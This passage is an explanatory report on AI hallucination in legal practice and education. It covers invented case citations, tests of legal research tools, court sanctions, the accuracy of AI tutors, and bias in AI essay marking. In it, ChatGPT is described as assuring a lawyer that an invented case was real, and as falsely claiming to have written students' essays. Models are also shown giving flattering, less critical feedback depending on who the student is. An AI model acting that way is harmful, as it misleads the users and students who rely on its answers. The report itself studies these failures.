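Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England follow earlier decisions, so lawyers there support their arguments by citing cases. American citations have a rigid form. For example, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023) starts on page 443 of volume 678 of the Federal Supplement's third series, and "S.D.N.Y." stands for a federal trial court in New York. A model trained on many such citations can produce two party names, a volume and a page as easily as it produces a date after "was born on".

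Most cases are also obscure. A few landmark decisions appear in thousands of later judgments and articles, but most appear in hardly any. By the reasoning behind the singleton bound, models should make more errors about cases than about statutes, which are fewer and cited repeatedly. Consistent with this, *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that models got 66.9% of their references to precedents wrong, compared with 14.8% of those to legislation.

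Even a real case is useful only if its holding, the ruling on the point that decided the dispute, supports the argument. Suppose a tenant's lawyer needs authority for the claim that a landlord must repair a boiler within a week. A case that a landlord lost after ignoring a broken boiler for six months covers the same subject in the same words, but it does not establish a one-week limit. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that a case must come from the right jurisdiction and date, and suit the court and the stage of the proceedings. A model that looks for similar text can miss all of these requirements.

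### Four kinds of legal error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, collected examples of false citations from real court filings. The first three errors below come from their collection. The fourth comes from a test by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*

- An invented case. In a Nevada lawsuit, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist.
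- An invented quotation from a real case. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct from *Chambers v. NASCO*. The Supreme Court did decide that case, but the sentence is not in it.
- A misstated holding. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that people suing for defamation must show exactly what the defendant said. The case is real but does not address the point.
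- Overruled law. Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law on abortion. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

A database search reveals an invented case in seconds. Someone has to open the decision to catch an invented quotation, and read and understand it to catch a misstated holding. Detecting that a case has been overruled requires a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Free American databases generally lack one.

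Invented cases get most of the publicity, but misstated holdings are also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in one public tracker (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the claim.

### Tests of chatbots and research tools

The first large test, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It asked four models about randomly chosen federal cases, with questions ranging from whether a case existed to what the court had held. GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers and Llama 2 in 88%. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on cases from district courts, where federal trials take place. They also did better on prominent cases and jurisdictions. They often accepted false premises, for example by explaining why a judge had dissented when the judge had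 agreed with the majority.

Those models answered without looking up sources. Companies that sell legal research tools said that retrieval from their own databases had largely solved the problem of hallucination, and Magesh and colleagues tested that claim. They wrote more than 200 questions, set their method in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a proposition.

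By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study tested Practical Law rather than the company's main tool for researching cases. The researchers then added the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated more than Practical Law. The company also said its own testing found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Outsiders could not check that figure, but it may be compatible with the study, which deliberately included hard questions and false premises.

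Part of the dispute is about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". If that means only that each link opens a real document, the claim can be true even when the answer misdescribes every linked document. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since followed the vendors' marketing and found that most vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

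More recent tests cover systems that researchers built themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined two search methods with four models and tested them on questions about the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) and a national civil code in French. With the better search method, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim on 20.1% of the GDPR questions and 8.3% of the civil-law questions. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, did so on nearly half.

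GPT-5's error rate per claim was only 1.5% on the GDPR, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, so each answer had many chances to contain an error. The search method mattered as much as the model. With the other search method, GPT-5 made errors in 36.2% of its GDPR answers, more than the older GPT-4 did. These figures call for some caution because a stricter measure, which should count only some of these errors, gives a higher rate for several systems on the civil code.

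Chatbots without specialised databases have not improved steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

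Newer models also cited more cases per document, including lesser-known cases, which take longer to check. Even with web search, two leading models from late 2025 still made errors in about a third of their claims on legal questions in the HalluHard tests.

### When the right case is missing

Lawyers often look for a case that does not exist, because no court has yet ruled on the point. A good assistant would tell them so. Demir tested whether a model would do this, using 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, an existing set of excerpts from American judgments. Each passage cites a case but has its holding blanked out, and the model had to pick the holding from a list. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

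Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Demir also tested "decision models", a type introduced in 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30%, but it also answered "none" on 26.2% of the passages where the correct holding was available. Every text-generating model did so on fewer than 8%.

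Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the text-generating models, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks when no holding was right, but at least 660 more unnecessary abstentions. A lawyer would thus do about five extra searches to avoid one wrong citation, which is reasonable when the citation is going to a judge. The models in this test were mostly small and inexpensive, and Demir ran them with little reasoning, so stronger models may do better.

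Software can also check a finished brief. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and had AI agents look for them using legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but about 59% of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 24% of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, far more than in most real briefs, so in practice a larger share of the warnings would be false.

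### From *Mata* to the present

Lawyers became aware of the problem through Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata said a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty because the lawyers had kept defending the cases after the court questioned them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

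England's leading judgment is *Ayinde*, from June 2025, in which the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court or, in the worst cases, a crime.

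Problems continued after the warning, and *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 court cases in England and Wales that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed in the brief to a senior judge. The count also includes a case unrelated to false citations, in which a police officer misused Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

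People can also cite something an AI invented without setting out to use a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, apparently after an internet search produced an AI answer. Two judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory".

### What a count of cases leaves out

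Charlotin keeps the best-known list of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) of the American cases and lawyers for 587 (39%). Judges and expert witnesses made up most of the rest.

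These figures do not measure how often legal documents contain AI errors. Nobody knows how many people used AI without making a mistake, or made one that went unnoticed. Charlotin explains that the database covers court decisions about hallucinated content, not all fake citations. It includes an error only if somebody spots it and a court discusses it in a decision that Charlotin can find. Such decisions are easier to find in the United States than in many other countries. The database probably also captures a larger share of invented cases than of misstated holdings, which are harder to spot.

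The cause of an error can be uncertain too. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted checking them inadequately but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not decide where the cases came from. Another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out.

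The number of recorded cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. He had logged only 117 from the fourth by late November, but that quarter was unfinished and some decisions reach the database late. He attributes most of the fall to better models and tools, and does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts overall.

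His explanation is plausible, since lawyers' use of AI is rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But a fall in recorded cases could also mean that subtler errors, which courts miss, are replacing invented cases. Liu and colleagues' tests of free ChatGPT models do not show which explanation is right, because none of the models is newer than 2025.

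### Both sides in one Mississippi case

In 2023 Tom Withers III, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, for legal fees he said it owed him for work connected with a solar power project. His lawyer was from Louisiana and the city's was from Texas. Neither was licensed in Mississippi, so each needed the court's permission to appear and worked with a local lawyer.

ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that in November 2025 the court, while reviewing both sides' briefs, could not find some of the authorities they cited. Both out-of-state lawyers had used AI for research and drafting. The local lawyers approved the filings without checking the citations, according to eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers on Both Sides of a Case Cite Fake Hallucinated Cases* (2026).

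On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She wrote that their "practice of blindly relying on technology" had produced the false citations, according to the Mississippi Free Press. The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026) reports that she barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district's federal court for two years and cancelled the trial. The fines totalled $8,000, according to *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (Mealey's, 2026).

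The court did not punish Withers or the city, but both lost their lawyers and their trial date. 404 Media reports that Rob Freund, a lawyer who follows such cases, said two clients had in effect paid for a chatbot to argue against itself.

In an adversarial system, the lawyer who drafts a brief, the colleague who signs it, the opponent and the judge normally all check it. In this case, the drafting and local lawyers on both sides failed to do so, and the court had to. Local lawyers who merely pass on a colleague's filing miss every error the colleague missed.

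### Penalties

The sanctions of autumn 2026 range from a few thousand dollars to the loss of a case:

- In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing invented authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway.
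- In New Mexico, the state's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal against a murder conviction. ChatGPT had invented police testimony for the appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.
- In Nebraska, the Supreme Court removed the two fictitious cases and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.
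- In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

Most American penalties are nearer the lower end of the range. In Vaquill AI's analysis of Charlotin's data, 158 entries recorded a payment by lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case. Such totals often consist mainly of the other side's legal fees. An Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in fees, and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

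How lawyers respond when an error is found can matter as much as the error. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter had she or he been more forthcoming. In June another federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers for six months. According to the law firm Steptoe, they had described invented cases and quotations as typos. In the Oregon case, the lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the legal claims attached to them, which the court called a cover-up.

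It is unclear how well penalties deter these errors. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. However, a growing number of cases does not prove that sanctions fail, because far more people now draft documents with AI.

### Judges' own errors

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Julien Neals's decision in a shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey included invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes, named people who were not parties to the case. After a senator asked for explanations, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone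 out before the usual review.

Lawyers' errors can also end up in court orders, because American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order. In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. A false citation does more harm in an order than in a brief because people must obey the order until a court changes it.

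Neals and Wingate both tightened their review procedures. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that advises judges and staff to verify AI output. California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations, according to Demir. Recorded cases involving judges remain few. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts four American entries in 2025 and four more by late July 2026. Since judges do not usually sanction themselves, this count may miss more cases than the count for lawyers does.

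### Who must check

American federal courts already had a rule that covers false citations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that their legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies equally to people without a lawyer, and regardless of whether an error came from ChatGPT, a junior colleague or an expensive research service. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that errors are possible even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

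In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' existing duties of competence, honesty and supervision to generative AI. It told managers to set clear policies and said the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. This flexibility makes sense for a first list of ideas, but lawyers have little room to skip checks on citations in a court filing, because they cannot know whether a case supports their argument without opening it.

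A law firm's AI policy does not ensure that its lawyers follow it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the lawyer who signed a brief with invented quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how the lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She did not penalize the firm, which had required experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

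By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, as Magesh and colleagues note. Disclosure could help a judge decide which briefs to check first. But critics, including the legal scholar Maura Grossman and the former federal judge Paul Grimm, argued in 2023 that the orders duplicate existing duties, vary from court to court and leave unclear which software counts as AI. They also warned that the orders could discourage lawyers from using helpful tools.

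The critics have the better argument now that AI answers appear in ordinary web searches, because a lawyer may not know that a citation came from a model and so cannot disclose it. A duty to verify every citation covers that case too. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule on AI but decided against it. More recent proposals focus on verification. Demir reports that California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed making everyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings.

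### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Someone facing eviction without a lawyer may have no realistic source of help other than a chatbot. A model can explain a form, organize a complaint and suggest which laws to look up. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin, who has documented more AI errors than almost anyone, still considers AI a gain for access to justice.

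The same people are the least able to catch errors. Many do not know that AI can invent cases, and commercial databases are expensive. The way they ask questions may also lead to mistakes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who describe their problem in everyday terms, or start from a popular misconception about the law, are likely to get an answer that accepts the misconception. Das and colleagues found some support for this concern, as the systems they tested generally hallucinated more on questions written from a citizen's point of view than on those written from a legal expert's.

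Some errors harm people without ever reaching a court. If a chatbot tells a tenant that there are 30 days to appeal when there are only ten, the tenant may lose the home without filing anything, and no database of court decisions would record the error. The benefits are equally hard to count, since a successful claim drafted with AI looks like any other. The record of false citations therefore cannot show whether chatbots help people without lawyers on balance.

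Punishment alone is a poor way to deal with false citations from people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues argue that if courts raise penalties without making citations easier to check, these people may have to give up AI while professionals keep its advantages. People who represent themselves still have to answer for false citations, because these take up the other side's and the court's time. But a fine makes more sense for a person who ignored a clear warning and a free way to check.

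Canada comes closer to offering a free way to check that a case exists. Its CanLII database has judgments from all Canadian courts, with nearly complete coverage since 2001, and one tribunal observed that the check takes only a simple search. The United States has no equivalent, because the federal courts' own system charges by the page and free collections such as CourtListener have gaps. When Liu and colleagues gave AI agents genuine citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

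The same researchers suggest that courts use their standard guidance to warn unrepresented people about hallucinations, and screen citations when a document arrives. Screening would let a person correct an invented case before an opponent or a judge spends hours looking for it. A clerk would still need to check each citation the software flagged, because software that rejected genuine citations would shut out some of the people it was supposed to help.

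## Errors in education

Students mostly ask chatbots about things they do not yet know, so they are less likely to notice an error than doctors or lawyers, who can often recognise a wrong answer in their own field. A student's false belief can also last, because later lessons build on it. For example, if a chatbot tutor says that a p-value of 0.04 means a 96% chance that a drug works, the student may misread every trial in the rest of the course. The correct meaning is that, if the drug did nothing, results at least this extreme would occur 4% of the time.

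Some errors do little damage because they are obvious. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes AI feedback that invented birds and fish when discussing a statistics exam question about owners of dogs and cats. Other feedback explained two measures of correlation but left out that one of them, Spearman's, suits ordered categories such as exam grades, an omission that a student new to the term would have no reason to suspect.

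### How often AI tutors are wrong

An AI tutor's error rate depends heavily on whether it is given the right answer in advance. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two tutors based on GPT-4 at a high school in Turkey. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice math problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were in logic rather than arithmetic. GPT Tutor, which had the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes in its prompt, rarely made errors.

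Those results date from 2023. In 2024, two researchers at Berkeley reduced ChatGPT's errors to nearly zero in algebra, but its error rate in statistics was still 13%, according to The Hechinger Report.

Newer models still get some basic questions consistently wrong. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 standard multiple-choice questions on basic physics, 100 times each. It got 76% right in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. The questions were screenshots and the model could reply only with a letter, so a student who lets a current assistant reason first should get better answers. On two mechanics questions, the model chose the same wrong answer all 100 times, so a student who asked again to check would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

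The lowest published error rate comes from a trial in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports five factual errors (0.1%) in 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The model chatted with pupils aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, a mathematics platform, just after they got a question wrong. Its prompt included the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Human tutors read every draft before the pupil saw it and sent 74.4% unchanged.

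That figure is a minimum because, after the trial, the tutors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten. The count excludes any errors they had missed in the other 2,691. If five drafts in 3,617 contain an error, a pupil who receives 500 unsupervised messages has about an even chance of getting at least one with an error.

AI tutors that write their own exercises can also get the answer key wrong. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 13 AI tutors prepared students for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and students could dispute an answer. They disputed about 11% of the quantitative problems they answered with GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor. Students may have been mistaken in some disputes, but the tutors whose exercises experts rated best tended to receive fewer of them, which suggests that some were justified.

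A tutor must also work out what the student got wrong. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of AI as a language teacher, found that models caught 21% of learners' terminology mistakes with a general prompt and 89% when the prompt gave the discipline, topic and expected style. A word such as "significant" is fine in a letter but may be a mistake in a statistics report, so a model cannot reliably identify the mistake unless it is given the context.

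Learners do not always correct a mistake once it has been found. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a tutor that asked guiding questions led learners to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. On later questions about the skills they had practised, these learners scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had received only explanations. They did no better on a skill the session had not covered.

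### How many learners notice

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether learners catch a chatbot tutor's errors. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted specific false statements about the topic in its answers. The 177 participants, who included college students and older adults, could consult an online textbook and search the web. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

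Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university, reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the lower accuracy shows that many believed what they read. The researchers measured accuracy on problems from the same session, so the result does not show how long the false beliefs lasted.

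Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner knows little that an answer could conflict with. Women and people with less knowledge of statistics lost more accuracy when they encountered errors. Non-native speakers of English and people who had seldom used chatbots reported fewer errors.

Deutsch and Oca got a far more encouraging result from 38 engineering students, who each judged four of GPT-5.1's physics solutions. The students rejected the two wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements, but also wrongly rejected the two correct ones in 16 of 76. These students had already taken or were taking a course in the subject, and the survey asked them directly whether each solution was correct. A student working on an assignment gets no such prompt and encounters errors much less often. Students who used AI more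 often were worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, though with so few students and only four questions this link is tentative.

In a third experiment, errors seemed to matter little. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. Some learners received no feedback, while others received feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who had none. They also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder as a result.

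This is plausible for a tutor that is always wrong, because a learner soon stops trusting it. It offers little reassurance about a tutor that is right 99 times out of 100, because a learner who has come to trust it may accept the one wrong answer. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. The tests before and after also used identical questions, so they could not show whether learners had picked up a false idea that would mislead them on a different problem.

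Changing how the chatbot writes helps a little. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter answers made it easier for learners to spot faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, fewer people adopted its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

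### Errors or copying?

The Turkish experiment is the best-known evidence that AI can harm learning, and it shows why errors are only one way it can do so. In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Some classes practised with GPT Base, some with GPT Tutor and some with only their notes and textbook. The scores below are calculated by applying the estimated effects to the textbook classes' average.

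| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The students who had used it did not think they had learned less.

Students may have learned false methods from GPT Base's wrong answers, or learned nothing because they copied its answers. To distinguish these explanations, Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. Its logical errors greatly reduced students' performance during practice, and eliminated the tool's benefit on a problem where its reasoning always failed, but they had no detectable effect on the matching exam problem. This suggests that students were copying. Arithmetic errors also reduced practice performance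 about as much as logical errors, although students who were reading the working should have caught more of them. The most common message students sent GPT Base was a simple request for the answer.

Copying is therefore more likely to be the main cause, but the errors may also have contributed. The estimated effect of faulty logic on the exam was a loss of 2.9 percentage points, and the margin of error allows for a loss of more than 10. Students who copy a wrong answer without reading the reasoning are unlikely to remember that reasoning. As students use chatbots less for copying and more for explanations, false explanations could therefore matter more than they did in this school.

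### Learning gains

In most recent trials, students learned more with AI than without it, despite its errors. *StudentBench*, which ran in the summer of 2026, tested AI tutors whose messages nobody checked before students saw them. An hour with an AI tutor raised GRE scores by about 6 percentage points more than an hour of unrelated videos. Across all 2,383 participants, AI tutors did as well as human tutors to within a narrow margin, although the study could not establish this for the verbal section alone.

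Pupils tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. They got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the human-tutored pupils, though the difference could be due to chance. Pupils who received only a written hint got it right 56.2% of the time. Because a human approved every LearnLM message, the result is better evidence about a teacher working with a model than about a model working alone.

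*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered whole university courses. The researchers helped lecturers build their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and simulated clients, for classes with 7,200 students in all. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The gain may partly come from the thought lecturers put into redesigning their courses, since the comparison classes had no equivalent project. Of 1,157 students who suggested improvements, 10.5% asked for more accurate answers.

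Plain chatbots can help too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, they were 3.9 points ahead, though this result is less certain. Graders also rated the essays that students wrote from memory a week later, and found the AI group's slightly more accurate than the other group's, which suggests that the chatbot had not taught many false facts.

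As in Turkey, the results depended on how students used the chatbot. Students who asked it to explain things kept most of their advantage, while those who had it write for them handed in much better essays on the day but had no advantage a week later. This second group probably had fewer than ten students.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis of many studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, although better models should produce larger gains if errors were holding students back. Its explanation is that the tasks rarely needed more than the older models could do. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found no significant difference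 between help from ChatGPT and from human tutors, even with a model from that period.

These averages are good evidence that a tutor's benefits usually outweigh its errors, but they don't rule out harm to particular students. A student can answer two more questions correctly and still come away with a false belief, especially one the exam doesn't cover.

### Invented references

Students also use chatbots to find sources, but the early results were poor. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references, and GPT-4 made up 18%. Of GPT-4's real references, 24% contained substantive errors, so only about 62% of all its references were real and free of such errors.

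The rate of invented references can be far lower on well-studied topics. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites 2025 work by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references when asked about scientific topics with a broad consensus. Thousands of papers cite the standard works on such topics, so the figure is a poor guide for a dissertation on an obscure topic. When models can search the web, as in the HalluHard tests, the usual error is citing a real paper that does not support the claim.

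Professional researchers make the same mistake. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported 100 invented references in 51 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The company has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and one false reference does not make a paper's results wrong. But expert reviewers had read all of these papers, and students who copy references from published work have even less reason to doubt them.

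In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 418-page plan for modernising its schools and universities, which had taken about 18 months to prepare. CBC News reported that at least 15 of the plan's citations appeared to refer to works that did not exist. One was for a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, and the same citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film.

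Nobody has shown publicly how the citations got into the plan. A language model could easily reproduce an example from a style guide, because the example looks like a real reference, but a careless person could also have copied it. In either case, a search for the film would have exposed the error. The plan recommended, among other things, that the province teach students and teachers about the ethical use of AI.

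### Marking and feedback

When a model marks essays, its errors can disadvantage some groups of students more than others. In a 2024 study, Johnson and Zhang of the Educational Testing Service had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 school essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and compared its marks with those of human graders. GPT-4o marked all groups lower than the human graders did, by an average of about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points for Asian American students.

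The model was not given the students' race, and the cause of the gap is unclear. The model may mark good essays down more than weak ones. Asian American students, who had the highest marks from the human graders, would then lose the most even if the model treated equally good essays alike. A fair test would need to compare essays with the same human mark.

In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Tan, Phalen and Demszky asked four models, including GPT-4o, for written feedback on 600 persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They kept each essay the same and changed only what the prompt said about the student, such as race, gender or learning needs. When the prompt identified a student by race, language or disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism. The study compared the wording of comments rather than marks, so it does not measure any effect on grades.

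Excessive praise is harder to recognise as unfair than a low mark. A student whose argument has a gap may be pleased to read that the essay is powerful and leave the same gap in the next one. A teacher can remove the cause of this praise by not telling the model who wrote the essay. This would not help students who write in a stigmatised dialect, because the essay itself reveals the dialect.

### Asking a chatbot who wrote an essay

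Some teachers have asked a chatbot whether it wrote a student's work. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, which responded that it had written many of them. He told the class that he would give those essays no marks. The university investigated and cleared several students, while one admitted to using ChatGPT in the course. The university said that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the accusations.

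ChatGPT cannot tell whether it wrote a student's work, because it has no access to what it has written for other people. Some assistants can search their own user's earlier chats, but a teacher's account cannot search a student's. When a teacher asks "Did you write this?", the model still answers yes or no, just as it gives a date when asked for a birthday it doesn't know. OpenAI tells teachers that such answers have no basis in fact.

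A simple calculation shows what an uninformative answer is worth:

odds after a "yes" = odds before × P(yes | chatbot wrote it) / P(yes | student wrote it)

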